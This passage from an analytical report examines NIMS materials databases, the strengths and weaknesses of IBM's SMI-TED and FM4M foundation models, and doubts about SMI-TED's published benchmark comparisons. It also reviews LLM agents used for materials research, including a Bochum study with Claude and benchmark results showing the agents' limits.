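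NIMS's databases hold mostly measured data. PoLyInfo leaves out calculations, but AtomWork-Adv has both measured and calculated diffraction patterns, so anyone training a model on those needs to separate them. NIMS has also helped produce calculated data. Because open data on polymers were scarce, the PoLyInfo team worked with the Institute of Statistical Mathematics on RadonPy, a program that calculates polymer properties by molecular dynamics.

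Transfer learning is a common way to combine computed and measured data. A model first learns general patterns from a large dataset, often a computed one, and then adjusts to a small set of measurements. The measurements correct the simulation's errors, but only for the kinds of material they cover.

### The experiments nobody published

Chemists seldom write papers about polymers that failed to form or alloys that crumbled. PoLyInfo and AtomWork-Adv take their data from papers, so they contain few such failures.

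The lack of data on failed experiments does the most harm when a model has to judge whether a proposed material can be made. Suppose chemists try 100 recipes, 20 work, and they publish only those 20. A model trained on the papers can learn what the successful recipes have in common, but it has no examples of failure to compare them with. It may then be most confident about materials unlike any in the database, where its confidence is least reliable.

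The effect on other properties is milder but in the same direction. Authors are more likely to report a high strength or conductivity than a mediocre one, so a model may overestimate these properties in a typical new material.

Kinzoku has less of this problem because NIMS planned the tests and reports them as a series. It also has separate columns for the time to rupture and the time elapsed. The elapsed time is presumably there for samples that hadn't broken when the test stopped or the data sheet was published. Deleting every row without a rupture time would remove the longest-lasting steels and make the model underestimate how long good steel survives.

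RDE and pinax could fill part of the gap. Researchers can register a failed experiment in RDE as easily as a successful one, and NIMS designed pinax to keep unsuccessful attempts at an analysis along with successful ones. But neither system requires researchers to record failures, and busy researchers have little reason to. Automated laboratories have an advantage because they can save every result by default.

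### Duplicates and leakage

Researchers test a model by holding back some of the data, training on the rest and comparing the model's predictions with the data they held back. If information about the test set gets into the training set, a problem called leakage, the model looks better than it is.

Test data can easily leak into training when a materials database holds several samples of the same material. In January 2024, PoLyInfo had about five samples for every polymer, blend or composite. Suppose a researcher puts a random 20% of the samples in the test set. If a polymer has five samples and one is in the test set, the chance that the other four are too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. In the other 99.84% of cases, the model has trained on at least one sample of the same polymer, so it can score well by memorizing that polymer and still do badly on a new one.

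Keeping all the samples of each polymer together when splitting the data helps, but PoLyInfo may list the same material under two numbers. Its editors file a mixed polymer as a plain "copolymer" if the paper doesn't state how the units are ordered, and under a different number if the paper states that the order is random. The database therefore has two entries for a polymer of acrylic acid and butyl acrylate. Some samples under the two numbers could be the same material, and a split by number could put them in both the training and test sets.

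Kinzoku's identifiers for pieces help with this problem. Matsuda and colleagues report that Junya Sakurai's team used them when building a creep model. Many rows had the same chemical composition but different test conditions, and the identifiers helped the team avoid counting a row twice or missing one.

They also used the identifiers to choose the test set through stratified sampling, which normally means taking a share from every group. If the groups were individual pieces, the same steel would appear in both training and testing. This would be a reasonable test for an engineer who has some results for a steel and wants to know how it will perform under another load, but a poor test of whether the model can predict the life of a steel that nobody has made yet.

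### Models trained on NIMS data

Sakurai's creep model is a good example of what the data can support. It predicts a steel's time to rupture from its chemical composition, the test temperature and the stress. The team trained it on the creep data sheets, which by 2025 covered 431 materials and 10,853 creep results, so they presumably had no more data than that.

Matsuda and colleagues don't list heat treatment as an input, although Kinzoku records it. This may not matter much for steels of a standard grade, because makers heat-treat them similarly. But a model with only those three inputs would predict the same life for two pieces that differ only in heat treatment.

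NIMS later rebuilt the work on pinax to compare three methods. Support vector regression fits a smooth function and ignores small errors. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Support vector regression gave the predictions closest to the measured lifetimes, and the other two methods also did well.

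Sakurai and colleagues have since studied creep using data from eight organisations that didn't want to share their results with one another. They used federated learning, in which each organisation trains a model on its own data and shares only limited information, such as the model's internal numbers. The team combined this information into a global model. Matsuda and colleagues report that the global model was more robust than one organisation's local model and performed better across all the datasets.

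This matters for Japan's plans because the June recommendations also rely on companies contributing data that they want to keep secret. However, the comparison partly favours the global model, since a local model has never seen the other seven organisations' data and should do worse on them. A company deciding whether to join would want to know how much the global model improves predictions for its own steels.

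The pinax paper, whose case studies NIMS (2026) summarises, describes two more models. One predicts the hardness of steel, and the other uses transfer learning to predict the thermal conductivity of polymers. The researchers chose them to show that pinax can track a complicated analysis, but a good record of an analysis does not guarantee an accurate model.

This evidence shows that a model can learn something useful from NIMS's data. Its main gap is that it doesn't show how much. Matsuda and colleagues don't give the sample size or error for either the creep model or the federated one, and the pinax guide ranks its three methods without stating their errors. A stronger test would leave all specimens of certain steels out of training, then compare the model's errors on those steels with the normal variation between repeated tests.

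The amount of data also limits what NIMS and IBM could train. Excluding the glass transition, PoLyInfo's 2024 total averages roughly 4,000 values per property, and rarer properties have far fewer. That is very little for training a large model from scratch. It is more promising for fine-tuning, in which a foundation model already trained on millions of molecules is trained further on a small set of measurements for one task.

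## How do IBM's foundation models for materials work, and how good are they?

IBM already has a family of foundation models that NIMS could fine-tune, called FM4M (Foundation Model for Materials), and has released the main parts as open source. An early member, SMI-TED, is a good example because *A Large Encoder-Decoder Family of Foundation Models For Chemical Language* (Soares, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and test results in detail. All six of the paper's authors work for IBM Research, in Brazil and California.

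### From a molecule to 768 numbers

SMI-TED reads SMILES, a way to write a molecule's structure as a string of characters. The string follows the bonds from atom to atom, with a letter for each atom, and usually leaves out the hydrogen. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written `CCO`, for two carbons and an oxygen. An equals sign stands for a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and matching digits mark two atoms whose bond closes a ring. Benzene, a ring of six carbons, is `C1=CC=CC=C1`.

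Soares and colleagues started with 113 million SMILES strings from PubChem, a public database of chemicals. The same molecule can have several strings (`OCC` is also ethanol), so they converted every string to a standard form and removed the duplicates. They also dropped strings that didn't describe a valid molecule, which left 91 million.

This cleaning removes information about how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. Two molecules can have the same atoms and bonds but different arrangements, like a left and a right hand. SMILES has symbols for the difference, but IBM's standard form omits them, according to *Physics-Embedded Machine Learning Model for Phase Equilibrium Prediction in Multicomponent Systems*. The paper describes a model that uses SMI-TED as a component and includes a second language model to make up for the loss.

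Software then cut each string into tokens, which are mostly single atoms or bond symbols. The 91 million molecules gave about 4 billion tokens, an average of 44 per molecule. SMI-TED can take up to 202 tokens at a time, enough for 99.4% of the molecules in PubChem.

The first training task is filling in blanks. The software selects 15% of the tokens. Of those, it hides 80%, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every selected position. Nobody needs to label the data, because the original string contains the answers. To do well, the model has to pick up regularities of chemistry, such as the fact that carbon normally forms four bonds.

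The encoder, the part of SMI-TED that does this, represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and revises the lists in 12 rounds. The core of each round is a weighted average over all the tokens in the string:

new list at position m = Σₙ wₘₙ vₙ / Σₙ wₘₙ

Here vₙ is a list computed from the token at position n, and the weight wₘₙ depends on the two tokens and how far apart they are. Distant parts of a string can therefore influence each other, which matters because neighbours in the molecule aren't always neighbours in the string. For example, the first and last carbons in benzene's string share a bond.

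The encoder outputs up to 202 lists of 768 numbers each, or 155,136 numbers in all. For most purposes, researchers want one short list, or vector, for the whole molecule. Many models average the lists, but nobody can recover the original lists from an average. SMI-TED instead learns to compress them into a single vector of 768 numbers, which Soares and colleagues call z.

The decoder then expands z back into 202 lists and predicts the token at each position. Training penalises every token the decoder gets wrong, so z has to keep enough information to rebuild the string. The decoder has 242 million of the model's 289 million adjustable numbers, or parameters.

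The IBM team first trained the encoder on 95% of the molecules and the compression and decoding part on the other 5%, because the encoder's early output was too unstable to rely on. Once that output stabilized, they trained both parts on all the molecules. Training took 40 passes through the data on 24 graphics processors (GPUs).

The team also checked whether z reflects how molecules fit together by trying to calculate the vector for a long carbon chain, such as `CCCCO`, from the vectors for two shorter ones, `CC` and `CCO`. A linear formula fitted to six examples explained 99% of the variation in the other 114, compared with 55% for MoLFormer, an earlier IBM model. But the longest chains had about ten carbon atoms and none had rings or branches, so the result may not extend to the molecules that chemists find difficult.

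### Fine-tuning and the eight experts

To predict a property such as solubility from the vector z, researchers train a second, smaller model on molecules whose solubility has been measured. They can leave SMI-TED unchanged and train only the smaller model, which is called using frozen weights. Or they can fine-tune SMI-TED, adjusting its parameters as well so that z becomes more useful for the task.

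IBM also built a larger version, a "mixture of experts". It has eight copies of SMI-TED, each fine-tuned for the task, and a small router that decides which ones to use for each molecule. The combined output is

y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for molecule x, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The router scores all eight experts, keeps the two with the highest scores and sets the other weights to zero.

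Suppose expert 3 scores 2.0, expert 6 scores 1.0 and the rest score less. The router raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum, 10.11. The weights are then about 0.73 and 0.27, so

y ≈ 0.73 E₃(x) + 0.27 E₆(x)

The other six experts don't need to run, so the model uses only about 580 million of its roughly 2.3 billion parameters for any one molecule, plus the router.

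The mixture beat both versions of the single model on seven of the nine tests where Soares and colleagues compared them. Most of the gains were small. On ESOL, a set of solubility measurements, the error fell from 0.602 to 0.557, and on another set, Lipophilicity, it fell only from 0.541 to 0.538. These figures come from the best run of each version, so they show best-case performance. For a laboratory with one property to predict, a gain of this size may not justify fine-tuning eight models.

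### What the test scores show

Soares and colleagues tested the single model on 11 datasets from MoleculeNet, a standard collection. The largest, QM9, has 12 quantum properties for each of 133,885 small molecules. With frozen weights, SMI-TED's average error on QM9 was 7.49, worse than all the other models compared. Fine-tuning reduced it to 1.32, better than all of them.

That average is less informative than it looks because it combines errors in different units. One property, a measure of how far a molecule's electrons spread out, has an error of 14.72, while the errors on the other 11 add up to about 1.2. That one property therefore accounts for about 93% of the average, and a model could do much worse on several of the others without changing it much. SMI-TED has the best or second-best result on 11 of the 12 properties, but the comparison leaves out some strong competitors. *Large-Scale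 Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties* (Ross, Belgodere and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MoLFormer, reports that two models with access to the atoms' 3D positions had errors on energies 8 to 10 times smaller than MoLFormer's. SMI-TED's energy errors are only three to four times smaller than MoLFormer's, so it is probably still less accurate on energies than those two models.

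The improvement from fine-tuning on QM9 is also a poor guide to what NIMS could expect, because few NIMS datasets come close to QM9's 133,885 labelled examples. ESOL, with 1,128 molecules, is closer in size to PoLyInfo's data on a typical property. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 13% on ESOL, compared with 82% on QM9.

Fine-tuning sometimes made SMI-TED's predictions worse. For yes-or-no properties, the score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. On the HIV dataset (whether a molecule stops the virus from replicating), fine-tuning lowered the score from 80.5 to 76.9. On SIDER, a set of drug side effects, it went from 66.0 to 65.7, which is within the normal variation between runs. Soares and colleagues nevertheless write that fine-tuning improved performance on all the datasets. *On Improving Graph Neural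 Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026) reports similar trouble with a different kind of model. In early experiments, fine-tuning often brought negligible benefits and was sometimes harmful, so the team used frozen weights.

### The lead on BBBP

SMI-TED's most striking result is on BBBP, a set of 2,039 molecules labeled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. Soares and colleagues report a score of 92.3 for SMI-TED and 73.6 for MoLFormer. But Ross and colleagues, who introduced MoLFormer, reported that it scored 93.7 on BBBP.

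Different test sets probably explain the gap. Researchers normally divide BBBP with a "scaffold split", which puts all molecules with the same core framework of rings and links into either the training set or the test set, so that the model is tested on unfamiliar frameworks. In the standard version, every test molecule has a framework that no other molecule in the data has. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) describes an alternative, the "balanced" split, which assigns groups of molecules that share a framework at random and raises scores on BBBP by as much as 20%.

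In *BARTSmiles*, Chilingaryan, Tamoyan and colleagues (2022) marked the published BBBP results that they believed came from non-standard splits. The marked scores, including MoLFormer's 93.7, are all between 91 and 94, while the unmarked ones are all between 64 and 77. Soares and colleagues say they used the benchmark's original splits, but SMI-TED's score of 92.3 would be extraordinarily high for the standard split and is typical of the marked scores. They most likely tested SMI-TED on an easier split and compared it with a MoLFormer score from a harder one. Similarly, GROVER, another model in the comparison, has a score of 69.5 in the SMI-TED paper and 94.0 in the list of marked scores.

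The problem goes beyond BBBP. The table gives the fine-tuned SMI-TED's results beside both sets of figures for MoLFormer.

| Dataset | SMI-TED | MoLFormer, as quoted in the SMI-TED paper | MoLFormer, in its own paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBBP (higher is better) | 92.3 | 73.6 | 93.7 |
| ClinTox (higher) | 94.3 | 91.2 | 94.8 |
| HIV (higher) | 76.9 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| BACE (higher) | 88.2 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
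| SIDER (higher) | 65.7 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| Tox21 (higher) | 81.9 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| ESOL (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| FreeSolv (lower) | 1.22 | 2.34 | 0.23 |
| Lipophilicity (lower) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| QM8 (lower) | 0.0095 | 0.0102 | 0.0102 |
| QM9 (lower) | 1.32 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

With the quoted figures, SMI-TED does better on every dataset except HIV. With MoLFormer's own figures, it does better only on the two quantum datasets, ties on BACE and does worse on the other eight.

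The published scores don't establish whether MoLFormer or SMI-TED is the better model, because MoLFormer's own figures may come from easier dataset splits than SMI-TED's. The field has had this problem for years. The 2024 review *Transformers for molecular property prediction* tried to compare models of this kind and found a fair comparison infeasible, because research teams had split the same datasets differently and often copied each other's scores instead of rerunning the rival models.

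### An independent test

A comparison is more useful when every model is run on the same data splits. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) compared 24 neural networks, with their weights frozen, and four older methods this way on 25 datasets. The main baseline was ECFP, a "fingerprint" that counts how often each small cluster of atoms occurs in a molecule. ECFP needs no training and almost no computing power.

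MoLFormer averaged 79.80, practically the same as the ECFP fingerprint's 79.95. Only one network, CheMeleon, clearly beat ECFP, with 81.17, and its advantage was uncertain on 11 further datasets. Praski and colleagues didn't test SMI-TED, but it has the same basic design as MoLFormer and scores in the same range, so its average would probably have been close to ECFP's too.

Only four networks ranked above the fingerprint, and all four were trained to predict calculated chemical features of each molecule, such as its estimated solubility in fat. Most of the rest were trained on fill-in-the-blank or similar tasks. ChemFM, which comes in versions with up to 3 billion parameters, did worse than the fingerprint. So the training task may matter more than size, and IBM might gain more from changing SMI-TED's training task than from enlarging the model.

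The test kept the models' weights frozen, which puts models that depend on fine-tuning, as SMI-TED did on QM9, at a disadvantage. Its datasets are also mostly about drugs and toxicity, so a model could be mediocre on them and still be good at predicting the properties of a solvent or a plastic.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Chilingaryan and colleagues found that their language model lost to older methods on two toxicity datasets. When they combined its vectors with ECFP, the result nearly matched the best older method on one dataset and slightly beat it on the other. The fingerprint evidently held information that the model's vectors lacked. NIMS could try the same combination with very little extra work.

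### How FM4M combines several descriptions

SMILES is only one way to describe a molecule to a computer, and IBM has trained separate models for others. Ethanol illustrates the main ones:

- **SMILES:** `CCO`
- **SELFIES:** `[C][C][O]`, a similar notation in which any sequence of symbols gives a valid molecule, which makes it convenient for inventing new ones
- **A graph:** a network with the atoms as points and the bonds as links
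- **3D coordinates:** the position of each of the nine atoms, hydrogen included, or 27 numbers

In FM4M, each kind of data has its own foundation model, and a fusion step such as a mixture of experts combines their outputs. One published example is MoL-MoE, which combines SMI-TED with a SELFIES model and a graph model, according to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (Van, Verma and colleagues, 2025). The arithmetic is the same as before, but the experts take different descriptions of the molecule as input instead of being copies of one model. A simpler method is to place the vectors end to end and train on the result. *LLM-Fusion* (2025) calls this "naive" and uses a language model to merge the descriptions instead.

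The first three descriptions contain nearly the same information, since each records which atoms a molecule has and how they connect. Combining them can still help, because models with different designs make different mistakes. Only the coordinates add new facts about the molecule, but they are the hardest to get because someone has to calculate or measure where the atoms are.

By December 2025, FM4M was much larger than the original SMI-TED. Takeda told the Cabinet Office's panel that FM4M had several billion parameters and that IBM had trained it on several billion samples, using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. He also reported more than 500,000 downloads of the open models. Since 2024, IBM has added GP-MoLFormer, a version of MoLFormer for generating molecules, to the family. *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry* describes GP-MoLFormer and IBM's SELFIES model.

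Takeda called FM4M the largest in the world and said it had ranked first in various benchmarks. Whether it is the largest depends on if one counts a single model or the whole family. The BBBP example is a reason for some caution about the benchmark claim.

### Newer rivals

MIST, first released in 2025 by a team led from the University of Michigan, is the closest rival. It also learns by filling in blanks in SMILES strings. Its largest version has 1.8 billion parameters, about six times as many as SMI-TED, and its training set contained 2 billion molecules. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes versions fine-tuned for more than 400 properties, in one case with only about 180 labelled examples. The team has released the model and the training code.

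MIST improves on SMI-TED in two ways that would matter to NIMS. Its tokens keep the information on spatial arrangement that SMI-TED's standard form discards, and it can handle mixtures. For a mixture of two liquids, MIST predicts a weighted average of their values for a property and then a correction. If the pure liquids have values of 10 and 20, the average for an equal mixture is 15, and if the real mixture has a value of 17, the correction is 2. Battery electrolytes are mixtures, and good recipes often depend on these corrections.

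It is also fast. In a search for battery solvents, a small version with 28 million parameters assessed 90 million molecules in eight hours on eight GPUs, and the team picked the 63 with the best trade-offs. DFT would be far too slow for a search of that size, but the team used it to check some of the predictions.

*Monroe* (August 2026) shows how close molecular models have become in performance. On eight tasks with scaffold splits, the Monroe model averaged 0.853 and MiniMol averaged 0.847. The uncertainty on each figure is more than 0.03, so the two are effectively tied. CheMeleon, the only clear winner in the test by Praski and colleagues, came third with 0.811.

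Unlike these models, Zatom-1 covers crystals as well as molecules. In *ZATOM-1*, Morehead, Cretu and colleagues (2026) describe a material by its elements and the positions of its atoms. For a crystal, they add the lengths and angles of the repeating cell. They train the model to restore the elements and positions after random noise has been added to them. They then freeze the model and train extra layers to predict properties.

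Training on crystals also made Zatom-1 better at predicting the properties of molecules. This suggests that one model can learn something common to both, which would support the idea of a shared base for all of materials science. NIMS would find it more useful to know whether training on molecules improves predictions for crystals, because open databases contain far more molecules than crystals.

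### Do the models suit NIMS's materials?

NIMS's main collections cover polymers, inorganic crystals and metals. SMI-TED and most competing models were trained on small molecules, so they are poorly suited to some of this data.

SMI-TED's text input leaves out several features that can affect a polymer's properties. A polymer chain can have thousands of atoms, far beyond the model's limit of 202 tokens, so researchers usually write only the repeating unit, with a marker at each end. The model can read that string, but it doesn't include the chain's length, its branches or how the manufacturer processed it. SMI-TED also ignores the spatial arrangement of atoms. Natural rubber and gutta-percha, the hard material used in old golf balls, have the same repeating unit and differ only in the arrangement around a double bond. After IBM's clean-up, both would have the same string and therefore the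 same predicted properties.

NIMS and IBM could fix some of this without starting again. They could add numbers to the vector for chain length, spatial arrangement or whether a measurement came from heating or cooling, and train the final step on PoLyInfo. This would work only for samples where PoLyInfo records those details. IBM has some experience with polymers, as Takeda's slides include a project to design polymer films that filter carbon dioxide. It would be better to train a new version of SMI-TED on strings that keep the spatial information, which MIST has shown is practical.

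Crystals need a different kind of model. *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials* (2026) notes that they have no real equivalent of SMILES. The string `C` means methane, and no SMILES string in ordinary use distinguishes graphite from diamond, because they differ in a pattern of atoms that repeats without end. IBM's model for crystals, POS-EGNN, works from atomic positions. IBM trained it on about 1.4 million DFT-calculated arrangements of atoms from the Materials Project, an open American database. Competitors have used more data. Van and colleagues report that MatterSim was trained on 17 million calculated structures.

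These models learned mostly from calculations, so NIMS's AtomWork-Adv could add measured properties of crystals. IBM could fine-tune POS-EGNN on those properties, but the model would need a way to handle crystals in which two elements share the same position at random. Zatom-1, for instance, assigns one element to each position.

Alloys make that problem much worse. One of the steel tubes in Kinzoku contains 0.12% carbon by weight, or about one atom in 180. A model would need a repeating cell of about 180 atoms to include one carbon atom, but the crystals in Zatom-1's training set have at most 20 atoms per cell. A perfect description of the atoms in such a cell would still omit the grains, which are vastly larger, and the two rounds of heating that gave the tube its strength. Takeda's slides list SMILES and 3D coordinates among FM4M's inputs, but not heat treatment.

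Other developers' models share this gap. Van and colleagues found that most models work at the level of atoms or crystals, and that researchers have done little on grain boundaries, fracture or large-scale failure. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) gives a general reason: foundation models need so much data that they are limited to the parts of the field that have it. Kinzoku covers 1,071 materials, compared with SMI-TED's 91 million molecules.

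For metals, IBM and NIMS would have to train a new model, with composition, heat treatment and perhaps microscope images as its inputs. FM4M's modular design would let them add it without rebuilding the rest, and Takeda has suggested that each partner could keep ownership of the part it contributes. But the existing models would be little help, because steels have no SMILES strings, so the new model would have to learn almost everything from data on metals. It would also have to predict creep better than the simple regression methods NIMS already uses.

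## What can a language-model agent do with a materials database?

A foundation model such as SMI-TED makes one prediction at a time. Someone still has to choose the material, look up what chemists already know, and judge whether the prediction is believable. An agent can take over part of this work because its language model runs in a loop, calling one tool after another until it can answer.

The language model only writes text. Each tool is a program with a written description of what it does and what input it needs. When the model writes a request in the right format, the software around it (the "harness") runs the program and adds the result to the text the model reads next. For example, the model can write `reactions_byproduct_free_routes({"target": "SrSnS2", "top": 10})` to get up to ten ways to make the compound SrSnS₂ without byproducts. Many developers offer such tools through the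 Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic introduced in 2024, so the same tool can work with different agents.

### The agent in IBM Material DX

According to Takeda's slides of December 2025, the agent in IBM Material DX connects five things:

- a database of patents from several countries and of papers on materials
- an LLM with further training on materials texts, such as textbooks
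- an LLM that writes out chemical reasons step by step
- FM4M, along with smaller models that predict particular properties
- a chat interface for people who aren't IT specialists

The slides include a demonstration video but no measurement of how well the agent works as a whole. Two of the five parts are language models adapted to chemistry and materials, so IBM evidently thought a general LLM wouldn't be enough. General models have improved a great deal since then, and a German group has tried using a general LLM instead.

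### The Bochum study

In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) connected a commercial coding assistant, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, to their own data and models through MCP. They didn't retrain Claude or write a new agent. The group is at Ruhr University Bochum, which signed a memorandum with NIMS in 2025.

The group's main resource is Alexandria, an open database of about 15 million DFT calculations on crystals. It also has more than 400 million candidate structures from a faster, machine-learned approximation of DFT. The agent could write its own database queries, generate new crystal structures, estimate their energies, predict more than ten properties and search the literature. It could also read the group's notes on how to assess a material.

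The newest resource is a graph of chemical reactions. Alexandria contains 193,416 stable compounds, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same atoms has a lower energy. They form 18.7 billion pairs. For each pair, A and B, a program looked for the arrangement of the same atoms with the lowest energy:

minimise y_A E_A + y_B E_B + Σ nᵢ Eᵢ

subject to y_A c_A + y_B c_B + Σ nᵢ cᵢ = c_A + c_B

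Here E is a compound's energy and c lists how many atoms of each element it has. The amounts of A and B left over are y_A and y_B, and nᵢ is the amount of compound i that forms. The second line keeps the number of atoms of each element constant. If y_A and y_B are both below 1, the two compounds react. This was the case for 17.4 billion pairs, while the other 1.3 billion can stay in contact unchanged.

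A chemist can use the graph to choose ingredients and to check whether a product would react with its container. Barium titanate, for example, is the usual material in ceramic capacitors, which Japan sells in large numbers. The graph has 688,006 pairs of compounds whose barium and titanium would all end up in barium titanate. Only 284 of these pairs leave a by-product that a laboratory could remove. Six leave no by-product, and chemists already knew four of those.

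### A solar material in 45 tool calls

In their first example, Pires and colleagues asked for a solar-cell semiconductor made from abundant, non-toxic elements. It had to be something that nobody had tried in a cell and that a laboratory could actually make. The agent worked unattended and answered after 45 tool calls, in 4 minutes and 20 seconds:

1. It read the group's procedure for assessing a material and looked up how the database was organised.
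2. It queried the database for compounds that were stable, contained nothing toxic or expensive, and had a band gap of 1–2 electronvolts (eV). For the gaps it used values from TB-mBJ, a more accurate method than ordinary DFT.
3. It picked SrSnS₂, with a gap of 1.6 eV. The reaction graph showed that the best synthesis, from SrS and SnS, would release only 6 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, so the agent dropped it.
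4. It followed a family of similar structures to Sr₂ZnP₂. Chemists had made this compound once, in 2011, but the agent found no measurement of its band gap and no solar cell.
5. The database had no TB-mBJ gap for Sr₂ZnP₂, so the agent ran a property model, which predicted 1.63 eV.
6. It used the graph to plan a synthesis.

The third step illustrates what the graph adds. In a furnace, the strontium and tin atoms in SrSnS₂ could swap places at random, and disorder makes a hot material more stable. For an ideal half-and-half mixture, the gain in stability is kT ln 2 per metal atom, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 K (727 °C), this is about 60 meV per metal atom, or 30 meV per atom when the sulfur is included. That is five times the 6 meV from the reaction, so the furnace would probably produce a disordered alloy rather than the compound in the database.

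To make Sr₂ZnP₂, the agent proposed combining strontium, zinc and phosphorus in the ratio 2:1:2, holding the mixture near 400 °C to use up the phosphorus slowly, and then firing it at 900–1,000 °C. It recommended a crucible of boron nitride, graphite or magnesium oxide, because the product would react with bare silica or alumina. It also explained how to diagnose a failed attempt from its X-ray pattern. Traces of SrZn₂P₂ would mean too little strontium, and traces of Sr₃P₂ would mean that zinc had boiled away.

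Pires and colleagues later calculated the band gap with TB-mBJ. The smallest gap is 1.50 eV, but it is indirect, so an electron can cross it only with a vibration of the crystal. The direct gap, which matters more for absorbing light in a thin layer, is 1.64 eV. The predicted 1.63 eV is within the model's usual error of 0.17 eV for both gaps, although the agent had wrongly described the smallest gap as direct. Because this check compares two calculations, the real gap could still differ. Both calculations assumed an orderly arrangement, but half the zinc sites were empty in the crystals from 2011.

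Sr₂ZnP₂ would also be difficult to use because it reacts with water and gives off phosphine, a toxic gas. A laboratory would have to handle it in a sealed glovebox and encapsulate the finished cell. The agent's output did mention this.

### The same question with fewer tools

The group put the same question to the same model twice more, with fewer tools each time.

| | All tools | Without the reaction graph | Web search only |
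| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Time | 4 min 20 s | 2 min 41 s | 1 min 1 s |
| Proposal | Sr₂ZnP₂ | KCuZrS₃ | Ba₃Zr₂S₇ |
| Band gap | 1.63 eV, predicted | 0.90 eV in the database; the agent guessed 1.3–1.9 eV | about 1.3 or 2.0 eV, because published studies disagree |
| Synthesis | computed checks of ingredients, crucible and atmosphere | a general method, with temperatures to come from a 1992 paper | adapted from films of a related compound |

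Pires and colleagues conclude that the agent is useful because it can access data. The runs partly support this. With web search alone, the agent could only repeat what papers reported about stability and could not check which other compounds might form.

However, removing the graph also removed the group's written procedures, its rules of thumb and its table of facts about compounds, so the comparison can't separate the value of 17.4 billion computed reactions from the value of these few pages of advice and facts. No outside chemists rated the three answers blind. Some might have preferred Ba₃Zr₂S₇, which other researchers have already grown as crystals and which the agent described as a stable ceramic.

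In the run without the graph, the agent argued that the database's band gap of 0.90 eV was too low because the method underestimates gaps in similar copper sulfides, but it quoted the measured gaps of those sulfides from memory. NIMS could supply these values from a database of measured properties, such as AtomWork-Adv.

### Two harder questions

The agent was asked whether the well-studied barium–zirconium–sulfur system contained an unknown compound. It found Ba₄ZrS₆ in the Alexandria database and no mention of it in the literature. But if Ba₄ZrS₆ is stable, then Ba₂ZrS₄, which chemists have made, shouldn't be. By calculation, the reaction that decides between them releases 18 meV per atom, but computed energies for sulfides are typically off by 83 meV. Because the tool's output included this typical error, the agent could conclude that the calculation didn't settle the matter, and it proposed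 the reaction as an experiment.

In the other example, the researchers continued the conversation about solar cells and asked for a material that withstands air and moisture. The agent designed Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅ by swapping elements in a known compound, and the result turned out to be in the database already. After another message, it generated 50 new structures and found a promising form of SrZrCu₂S₄. It kept Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅ as its first choice, even though the property model predicted a band gap of only 0.68 eV, and asked for a more accurate calculation. The researchers ran one and found that Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅ had a gap of 0.98 eV, too small for a solar cell, while SrZrCu₂S₄ had a direct gap of 1.63 eV.

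These are all single runs on questions the group chose, and another run might have gone differently. The researchers didn't make any of the proposed materials. Anthropic gave them free use of Claude, which is a mild reason to be cautious about their enthusiasm.

The reaction graph is good at producing possible routes, but it needs a separate method for choosing among them. When the group ranked routes by the energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at recovering the ingredients chemists had used, because the most energetic reactions involve reactive metals and peroxides, which chemists avoid handling in air. Ranking by fewest ingredients and then by gentlest reaction put the chemists' choice in the top ten for 92.5% of 1,510 published recipes. The typical list had 42 options.

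### How often agents get it right

Benchmarks give a better idea of reliability. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) turned 15 recent computational studies into 94 tasks, such as preparing a DFT calculation or analysing its output. With full instructions, agents built on nine LLMs passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of the tasks. In the hardest condition, which combined several steps in a row with less guidance, six of the models passed between 33% and 88% of their runs.

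Many failures occurred because the agent didn't notice that something was wrong. In one chain of calculations on a magnetic material, nine of the 15 failed runs had a clear warning in the program's output, either an intermediate value four to eight times its normal size or a calculation that hadn't converged. The agent carried on each time, and some final values were off by more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers learn to spot such problems through practice and seldom write down what they learn.

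Tasks about metals are harder still. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 tasks about alloys, without tools. The models fully completed only 13.5% to 19.0% of the tasks. They scored 92–99% on calculations when the question supplied the numbers, but 23–31% when they had to estimate a value for a particular alloy and treatment. In one case, an alloy had been cold-rolled and then heated at 750 °C for five minutes, and new grains had replaced 57.8% of the old structure. Three models estimated 50%, 80% and 25%.

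The same team then let two of the models search for and read papers for 20 tasks that models had failed, leaving out the papers that contained the answers. Scores rose by only 1.6 points for Astra and 4.2 for Fable, partly because the related papers described different conditions. A third test imitated a laboratory in which results arrive one by one. As measurements came in, the score for quantities still hidden rose from 32.0% to 37.5% for Astra and from 21.4% to 37.7% for Fable. But the new results also made some good estimates worse, and only five of the ten that were very accurate at the start stayed that way.

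This qualifies the Bochum examples, because information about a slightly different material helps an agent only a little. These models lacked data like Kinzoku's records of individual steels, which include heat treatment and test conditions.

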